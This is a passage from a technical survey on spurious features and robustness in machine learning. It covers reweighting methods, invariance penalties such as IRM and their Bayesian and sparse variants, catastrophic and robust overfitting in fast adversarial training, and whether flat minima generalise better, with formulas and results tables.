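Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group g. At C = 2, the best setting on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56, but would add only 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Training therefore keeps lowering the small group's loss even after it has fallen below the other groups' losses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment doesn't replace regularisation, because a network with zero loss on every example still minimises the adjusted objective.

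### Why reweighting leads back to the ERM solution

Group DRO works by giving more weight to examples from groups with high loss. Importance weighting, an older method, gives each example a fixed weight, usually larger for rarer groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse all such methods together. At each step t, the method minimises a weighted loss

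$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and may change during training. ERM is the special case with equal weights.

Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples, and use squared loss. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where η is the step size. Whatever the weights are, the step is a combination of the training inputs $x_i$. The total movement from the starting point is also such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination fits every label exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at that same point, and so does ERM. The weights change only the route.

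A small case shows why the shared endpoint can be a spurious solution. It has ten training examples, each labelled +1 or −1. Each example has a shape feature equal to its label and a colour feature of size 2. The colour feature has the same sign as the label in nine examples and the opposite sign in the tenth. Each example also has a private feature of size √10 that no other example has, like a speck in one photograph. The model is linear, and all its coefficients start at zero. The table shows the model's output on new examples labelled +1, whose private features did not appear in training. A positive output is correct.

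| Training method | Colour agrees with the label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| No ℓ2 penalty, any positive fixed weights | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty, equal weight per example | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty, equal weight per group | 0.11 | 0.03 |

(The strong penalty is five times the sum of squared coefficients, added to a weighted average of half the squared errors.)

Without the penalty, the model fits the tenth example mainly through its private feature and keeps using colour for the rest. A shape-only solution also fits all ten examples exactly, but gradient descent from zero doesn't reach it under any weighting. The strong penalty discourages memorising the tenth example, so the weighting begins to affect what the model learns. With equal weight per group, the model gets the new examples right, although its outputs are small. With equal weight per example, it gets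 the tenth example wrong even in training, as ERM did with the smallest group on Waterbirds.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this convergence by training a 784-parameter linear model on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, and still did with a small ℓ2 penalty (coefficient 0.1). With a coefficient of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods reached different solutions.

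The result extends to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the example weights settle at positive values and training runs long enough, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks shrinks to zero as the width grows. With an ℓ2 penalty that still lets the training loss fall below ε, the difference is at most of order √ε. Regularisation therefore has to raise the training loss noticeably to have much effect. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but whatever the example weights, their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap.

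The theorems cover only reweighting, but the same argument applies to V-REx and IRMv1 in linear models with squared loss. Their objectives depend on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples, so every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs. If training starts from the same point as ERM and reaches zero loss, it ends at the ERM solution.

Real networks are not infinitely wide, and developers can stop training early, so the limit may not predict how a particular network behaves, as the 17-point gap on Waterbirds illustrates. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some tasks but cite real-world benchmarks where these methods still barely improve on ERM. They suggest changing the solution that training reaches, for example by using more training data or starting from a better pretrained model. Another option is a loss that falls more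 slowly than the logistic loss for confident correct answers. In linear classifiers, this makes the classifier's final direction depend on the weights given to the training examples.

### Weakening the regulariser step by step

In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied how the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group changes as regularisation weakens. They used DP-SGD, a privacy-preserving training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update, so that no single example has much influence on the final model. The parameter ε measures how much influence remains. A larger ε means weaker privacy and weaker regularisation.

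On CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group grew as ε increased. This is the direction their theory predicts. They prove that the expected gap in any bounded measure, such as the accuracy of one group, is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. With δ close to zero, the bound is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but 46 points at ε = 1 and 76 points at ε = 2. At the higher privacy settings, the bound is informative. At weaker ones it allows almost any gap, so a small gap there is an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

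A small gap also makes reweighting effective. On CelebA, sampling rare groups more often had little effect on test accuracy for blond men with ordinary training, but improved it with DP-SGD. For ε between 2 and 12, it reduced the difference in accuracy between groups by 40 to 60 points, while overall accuracy fell by about 8 points.

Where privacy is not required, Kulynych and colleagues keep only the gradient noise. They compared it with an ℓ2 penalty for group DRO on five datasets, with early stopping available in both cases. Noise gave higher worst-group accuracy on three, including MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% against 75.9%. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it did much worse, at 56.4% against 67.3%. (A later section covers a version of group DRO that penalises sharpness.)

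### Can any method fit all the data and still be invariant?

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some problems every method that fits all the training data fails. Ending at the ERM solution is therefore not always just a defect of particular algorithms.

Their problem has two training environments and a linear classifier w. An input consists of the label times an invariant direction $\mu_c$, plus the label times θ times a spurious direction $\mu_s$, plus normally distributed noise in many dimensions. Only θ differs between environments. The classifier's error rate at a given θ is

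$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

where σ is the noise level and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w responds at least as strongly to the spurious direction as to the invariant one, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1. The error rate there is at least one half, no better than guessing.

Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. When there are far more dimensions than examples, the classifier is effectively a weighted combination of the training examples, and it must give each one enough weight to fit it. Every example from the first environment also contains the spurious direction, so removing that direction from the classifier would require the weights on those examples to cancel out. This conflicts with fitting each example by a positive margin.

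Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable dimensions and signal strengths, any method that fits all the training data with a margin, however small, has a worst-case error of at least one half with 99% probability. An invariant classifier that fits all the data exists, but no method can reliably identify it from the training data. The proof requires the spurious signal to be stronger than the invariant one, unless one environment is much smaller than the other or the required margin is large.

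In the same setting, a two-stage method provably works. It first trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then combines the two classifiers by choosing just two coefficients, with the invariance constraint computed on the other half. Two coefficients cannot memorise a dataset, so the constraint still carries information. (Retraining only a network's last layer, which the section on detection covers, uses a similar division of labour.)

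The simulations used 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and group DRO did clearly better than ERM under the worst-case shift. As the number of dimensions grew, these three methods began to fit every training example and their accuracy fell towards that of ERM, while the two-stage method kept its advantage.

On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed network, penalising differences between backgrounds in the share of positive examples it missed. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, however many features they used.

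### Bayesian and sparse versions of IRM

Lin and colleagues keep the invariance penalty but make it harder to satisfy by memorising. IRMv1 checks a single classifier on top of the representation Φ. Their method, Bayesian IRM, estimates a probability distribution over classifiers for each environment, $q_e$, and a shared distribution, q, for the pooled data. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_e\Big(\mathbb E_{w\sim q_e}[\ln p(D_e\mid w,\Phi)]-\mathbb E_{w\sim q}[\ln p(D_e\mid w,\Phi)]\Big)$$

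where $D_e$ is the data from environment e. It measures how much better the environment's own classifiers explain its data than the shared ones do. If the representation contains only shape, the two distributions converge as the data grow, and the penalty goes to zero. Averaging over many classifiers makes the penalty less sensitive to one that happens to fit the sample. The extra training time was about 50% for a small network and 10% for a ResNet-18.

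The advantage is largest when data are scarce. The table shows test accuracy on ColoredMNIST, alongside that of an oracle trained on images without the colour cue.

| Training images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| V-REx | 69.1 | 63.4 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Oracle | 72.5 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

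With 10,000 images and no ℓ2 penalty, IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy in training and 21.8% in the test. The usual regularisers, stronger ℓ2 penalties and early stopping, raised test accuracy to at most 50.7%, about the same as guessing. With the strongest ℓ2 penalty, training accuracy also fell to 50.5%, so the network had stopped fitting the noisy labels but had also stopped learning the digits' shapes. Bayesian IRM avoided fitting the noisy labels while still learning the shapes, and reached 66.7% in training and 66.4% in the test.

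In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) limit the number of connections the network can use. They first show that in a linear model with more features than training examples, using every feature brings the IRMv1 objective to zero. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model that ignores the invariant features can also reach zero. This holds however the environments differ, so adding more varied ones does not help.

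Their method, Sparse IRM, puts trainable random on-off switches, like those of Fan and colleagues, on the connections in the representation and caps the expected number in use throughout training. Pruning after training can be too late, because the full network may already rely on spurious features. On ColoredObject, where the spurious feature is the background colour, IRMv1 reached 72.5%, a prune-after-training method 58.4% and Sparse IRM 87.4%, close to the oracle's 87.9%.

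The next table shows test accuracy on ColoredMNIST with 50,000 images as the network's hidden layers grow wider.

| Units per hidden layer | 64 | 160 | 390 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Sparse ERM | 15.0 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Oracle | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

IRMv1 does best at a moderate width. Sparsity alone hardly improves ERM, so Sparse IRM's gain comes from combining sparsity with the invariance penalty. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to predict an image's colour from the first network's representation. It was correct on 89.2% of test images when the first network was trained with IRMv1, and on 50.0%, the rate for guessing, when the first network was trained with Sparse IRM.

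The theoretical support for Sparse IRM is less secure. Zhou and colleagues state a theorem that a sparse linear model selects exactly the invariant features once the number of examples exceeds a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The theorem sets the cap to the true number of invariant features. A developer would not usually know this number, but the experiments were not sensitive to the cap. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) describe their finite-sample analysis of the method as the "first correct" one, which implies that the earlier proof has an error.

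Sparse IRM also falls well short of the oracle on CifarMnist, a harder image task. Each example pairs a small photograph, whose content determines the label, with a digit that is the spurious feature. Sparse IRM reached 63.9%, compared with 59.3% for Bayesian IRM, 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for the oracle.

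## Does weakened adversarial training produce the same kind of solution?

Adversarial training makes a classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input, such as a faint pattern added to a photograph. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

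For each training image $x_i$, the inner maximisation looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights to lower that worst loss. No pixel value may change by more than ε, which is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

An invariance penalty uses differences between environments to identify unstable features. Adversarial training needs only one source of data, but the developer has to specify in advance which changes the model should withstand. It is no substitute for an invariance penalty, because a ColoredMNIST model that relies entirely on colour could withstand every 8-step change in pixel values. Turning a bright red digit green changes some of those values by up to 255 steps. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, also cites evidence that adversarial training reduces robustness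 on some datasets that differ from the training data.

This objective has no λ. Its strength depends on ε and on how thoroughly training searches for the worst change, and a developer short of computing time will search less.

### Searching with a single step

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result to the limit, and repeats. Ten steps need ten extra gradient computations for every update of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step instead:

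$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

If the loss is linear in the input within the limit, this step finds the worst possible change.

Wong and colleagues compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured each model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under a multi-step search, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

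| Search used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

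The models with zero robust accuracy first became fairly robust, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step had approximated PGD well.

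### How a model can resist one step and nothing else

A small example shows how the approximation breaks down. Let t be the distance the input has moved in one direction, as a fraction of the limit, and compare two models on a single training example:

| | Straight loss, 0.6 + 0.3t | Curved loss, 0.6 + 0.5 sin(πt) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the unaltered input | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss after one full step (t = 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
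| Highest loss within the limit | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Both losses rise at t = 0, so FGSM moves to t = 1 in each case. The curved loss has fallen back to 0.6 there, so single-step training favours the second model, although its true worst case is higher. A search with smaller steps would find the peak at t = 0.5. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks. PGD tended to find changes near the limit on a robust model, but more of them lay further inside it on a collapsed model.

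Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this curvature by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout. In the small example, alignment is 1 for the straight loss and 0 for the curved one. In the recorded collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

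The failure can occur in a network too small to memorise its training set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find any filter responsible for the failure.

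They also tested why a random start helps. A random start makes the average change smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by giving the model more varied changes to learn from, but PGD training worked just as well when every pixel had to change by the maximum amount (50.6% against 50.5%), so variety is not essential.

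A random start raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. A random start may also only postpone the collapse, which it delayed from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022).

### What happens as the alignment penalty weakens?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

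$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\,1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

where η is a random change within the limit. In the small example, the penalty is 0 for the straight loss and 1 for the curved one. The totals are then 0.9 and 0.6 + λ, so the robust model wins once λ exceeds 0.3. This is the same kind of critical weight as in linear regression.

The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs.

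| Training method | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy at ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

The 9.9% figure for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points because only some runs collapsed. GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run, but it made FGSM training about three times slower.

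Andriushchenko and Flammarion then varied λ at ε = 16/255. The best value was 2, and anything from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. Above that range, accuracy declined slowly, but with a small λ, some or all runs collapsed. Setting λ too low therefore reduces robust accuracy far more than setting it too high, and a single successful run is weak evidence that λ is large enough. The required weight also depends on ε, so they used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255.

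The collapse does not always happen. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, plain FGSM stayed robust at 2/255 and 4/255 without any penalty. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

### Robustness can also fade under a thorough search

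Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a slower failure, which they call robust overfitting, that occurs even with multi-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, with a perturbation radius of 4/255, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

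In catastrophic overfitting, the model withstands only the weak search used in training, and a stronger search fools it even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the model still withstands the full search on the training images, but much less often on new ones. GradAlign does not prevent robust overfitting, which is closer to the memorisation described in the previous section, except that ordinary regularisation helps less. Stopping early, based on 1,000 held-out images, gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 55.2% for training to the end with the best ℓ2 penalty.

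The robust loss also becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights during robust overfitting. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network that ended training with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. Up to its best epoch, small random changes to the weights hardly affected the robust loss, but after that their effect grew steadily. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, also found that flatness declines during robust overfitting, so early stopping selects flatter minima.

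Adversarial weight perturbation builds flatness into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \rho(\theta+v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v_l\|\le r\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Here ρ is the adversarial loss and r limits the size of the weight change. Each update finds the worst input changes, moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the batch's loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This adds about 8% to training time.

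On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 20.8% to 30.3%. Accuracy at the best epoch rose less, from 27.2% to 30.7%, so most of the benefit comes from preventing the late decline.

But the flattest model is not the most robust one. Setting r to 0.02 gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test, but robust accuracy fell on both, because the network could no longer learn the training data well. (The next section takes up the wider debate about flatness.)

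### What does lowering the weight in TRADES give up?

TRADES has an explicit robustness weight, which makes it closer in form to an invariance penalty. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could push across the decision boundary. In its common form for networks, TRADES minimises

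$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on unaltered inputs. The second measures how far a permitted change can shift the model's predicted probabilities, and it does not involve the label. (The original paper divides by λ inside the second term, so there a larger λ means a weaker penalty.)

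"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example of the two extremes. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50%. TRADES approaches the first classifier as the robustness weight goes to zero and the second as the weight grows without limit. If λ directly multiplies the boundary error (robust error minus natural error), the total loss is λ for the striped classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so the striped classifier has the lower loss when λ is below 0.5.

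The striped classifier's rule is exactly right for unaltered inputs, so it does not rely on anything spurious. Lowering λ improves accuracy on unaltered inputs but reduces protection against altered ones, and whether that is a mistake depends on which inputs the model will receive. Anchor regression involves a similar tradeoff. The TRADES penalty also does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with it to convergence, robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

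### Causes and remedies in recent work

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46% throughout.

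Pan tested the network at points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. On lines computed after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, with no barrier along the way and no improvement at the end. Pan concludes that the network drifts off a plateau and that the training loss provides almost no force to bring it back.

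This does not fit well with the idea that training finds a better minimum of the one-step objective. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss fell during the collapse while the PGD loss rose about tenfold. Pan's measure may also understate the change. The training protocol softens the labels so much that even a perfect classifier would have a loss of at least about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for guessing. If the measured loss includes this softening, a band of 7.5% either way covers a sizeable part of the range of losses a useful classifier can have. The collapsed weights may therefore have a lower training loss in some set-ups but not in others.

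Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying one-step method also penalises differences between the outputs for altered and unaltered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Pan notes that zero failures in four runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM, where the running average drifts too. In one collapsed run without the reset, robust accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while test robustness fell, so the drop in test robustness would not have triggered a reset.

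The table compares methods at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. NuAT and LIET are earlier one-step methods.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
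| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

(Plain FGSM is above zero because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.)

The best one-step methods now match multi-step training on these benchmarks, so a search that takes little compute need not lead to collapse. They are not equally reliable, though, as NuAT's results on the two harder datasets show. *SORA* (2026) also lists other approaches, including adding noise to the training attack, penalising abnormal adversarial examples and adapting the step size. Robust overfitting has no complete remedy either. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

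### Where the comparison with invariance penalties holds

Catastrophic overfitting most closely resembles the failure of IRMv1 that Kamath and colleagues found. Like IRMv1, FGSM replaces a hard inner problem with a slope measured at one point. In both cases, a model can pass the check without having the property the developer wanted, and the remedy is a better measurement. Strengthening the requirement can make the failure worse. A larger λ increased the reliance on colour in the IRMv1 counterexample, and a larger ε makes FGSM training more likely to collapse.

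It is less clear whether a collapsed model relies on a spurious feature. FGSM computes its change from the correct label, so the change may carry information about the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a model learns to respond to a planted pattern. On that account, the FGSM pattern is a spurious feature that predicts the label only under the training attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead reports that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The two accounts are compatible, but only the first makes the collapsed solution a spurious minimum in the sense used here.

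Developers also need different data to detect each failure. Wong and colleagues detect catastrophic overfitting with a five-step PGD search on a single batch of training images. Detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images, which can come from the same source as the training data. Neither test would reveal that a ColoredMNIST model relies on colour.

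## Are spurious minima sharper than invariant ones?

Spurious minima are sometimes sharper than invariant ones, but not reliably. In the most direct measurement, on Waterbirds, ordinary training ended at a much sharper solution than group DRO did. But a solution based on a spurious feature can be very flat. In large comparisons of trained networks, sharpness is a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data.

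### How to measure sharpness

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the common worst-case definition:

$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)$$

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss L within a ball of radius ρ around the weights θ. At a minimum, and for small ρ, it is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. That eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Average-case sharpness uses random changes to the weights and depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues.

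Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to have low loss throughout the ball. It updates the weights in the same way as adversarial weight perturbation, but uses the ordinary loss. SAM first moves the weights uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient for the current batch. This would be the point of highest loss in the ball if the loss were linear. SAM then applies the gradient computed there to the original weights, so each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

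Any comparison also depends on the loss used. In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, the pooled loss is quadratic, so its Hessian is the same at every point and cannot distinguish the two solutions. The worst-case measure does distinguish them, but it wrongly ranks the invariant predictor as sharper. With ρ = 0.05, the loss can rise by 0.0017 from the ERM predictor and by 0.0275 from the invariant one. The invariant predictor looks 16 times as sharp because it is not a minimum of the pooled loss, which falls from that point as the predictor puts more weight on colour.

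Adding a strong IRMv1 penalty creates a sharp minimum at or very near the invariant predictor. At λ = 10,000, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue there is about 15,000, compared with 2.7 for the loss alone (both summed over the two environments). The high curvature comes from the steep walls of the ravine described earlier and mostly reflects the size of λ. A fair comparison requires two solutions that are each near a minimum of the same loss, as when large networks fit all their training data in different ways.

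### The case for flat minima

In the usual argument, the test loss curve is the training loss curve shifted slightly sideways. This shift hardly changes the test loss of a solution at the bottom of a wide valley, but raises it much more in a narrow one. *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) accepts this argument in one dimension but notes that nobody has validated it for the high-dimensional loss landscapes of neural networks.

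Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, turned the picture into a bound for new environments. For a loss between 0 and 1, with high probability,

$$R_T(\theta)<\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\hat R(\theta+\delta)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{e}\mathrm{Div}(D_e,T)+C$$

Here $R_T$ is the loss in the new environment T, and $\hat R$ is the average training loss over m environments. Div is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to the same set of inputs. C accounts for the finite sample size.

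Only the bound's first term measures flatness, and the second is the same for every model. Suppose shape always indicates the right label, and colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test environment. The second term is then 0.75, whether the model uses shape or colour. The bound also assumes that one labelling rule holds in every environment, which the noisy labels of ColoredMNIST violate. For a network with 23 million weights and 10,000 training images, C alone is around 50 even if the space of possible weights is only three times as wide as ρ. The bound therefore motivates seeking flat minima but gives no usable guarantee.

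Their method, SWAD, averages the network's weights from every training step, starting when the loss on held-out images from the training environments stops improving and ending when that loss has clearly risen again. On PACS, the collection of images in several styles, they measured flatness as the average rise in loss when the weights were moved in 100 random directions. SWAD found flatter solutions than ERM, SAM and ordinary weight averaging in every test. In plots of the loss surface, the ERM solutions lay at the edge of a flat region and the averaged ones near its centre.

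SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy in unseen environments across the five image collections of the DomainBed benchmark, compared with published averages of 63.3% for ERM, 61.9% for V-REx, 61.6% for IRM and 60.7% for group DRO. Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on the largest collection, and their own ERM runs averaged 64.2%, so about 2.7 points of the gain over ERM come from SWAD itself.

It is less clear that flatness produced the gain. On PACS, SAM also found flatter minima on average than ERM, but its accuracy in unseen environments was 85.5% against ERM's 85.3%, a difference within the noise. Combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5% accuracy on DomainBed, worse than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the averaged weights too similar. If so, averaging helps partly by combining different solutions.

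These benchmarks mostly change the style or location of the images and do not reverse a particular cue. The closest to a test of a spurious feature was an ImageNet benchmark with misleading backgrounds, where SWAD's flatter solution raised accuracy from 8.7% to only 11.8%.

Schapiro and Zhao compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimiser, on rotated digits, brightened digits, forest data and school portraits from different decades. SAM's average gain over Adam was 3.4 percentage points, most of it from the brightened digits. They gave SAM ten times Adam's learning rate (the size of each training step), which may account for part of the difference.

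### Looking for a minimum that is flat in every environment

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, combine flatness with group DRO. As with DivIL, the concern is that a model may ignore the spurious feature but still rely on too few invariant ones. The method, ASGDRO, minimises

$$\max_{e}\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\rho}R_e(\theta+\delta_e)$$

This is roughly the highest value, across environments or groups, of the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. The algorithm moves the weights uphill on the loss, measures each group's loss there, counts groups with high losses more heavily, and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. The formula uses a separate uphill move for each group, but except in the toy example, the algorithm uses one shared move based on the pooled loss. This saves computation but no longer searches for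 each group's own worst direction.

The toy example has two weights, each representing a different invariant feature, and two environments with bowl-shaped losses whose lowest points are at −2 and +2 along one axis. Both bowls are wide in the first case, but in the second, one is about six times narrower along the other axis. (The text and the printed numbers are inconsistent about which axis is the narrow one.) Group DRO's lowest attainable loss is 0.07 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so it barely penalizes the narrow bowl. With a radius of 0.6, ASGDRO's lowest value rises from 0.08 to 0.57, which nearly eliminates the minimum.

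The example shows that the objective avoids narrow minima, but it assumes that both features are invariant. The paper's main theorem also assumes that all features are invariant, and shows that in a simple linear model the objective relies evenly on them. That argument doesn't rule out a flatness penalty also leading the model to rely on a spurious feature, so any protection against spurious features has to come from the group DRO part.

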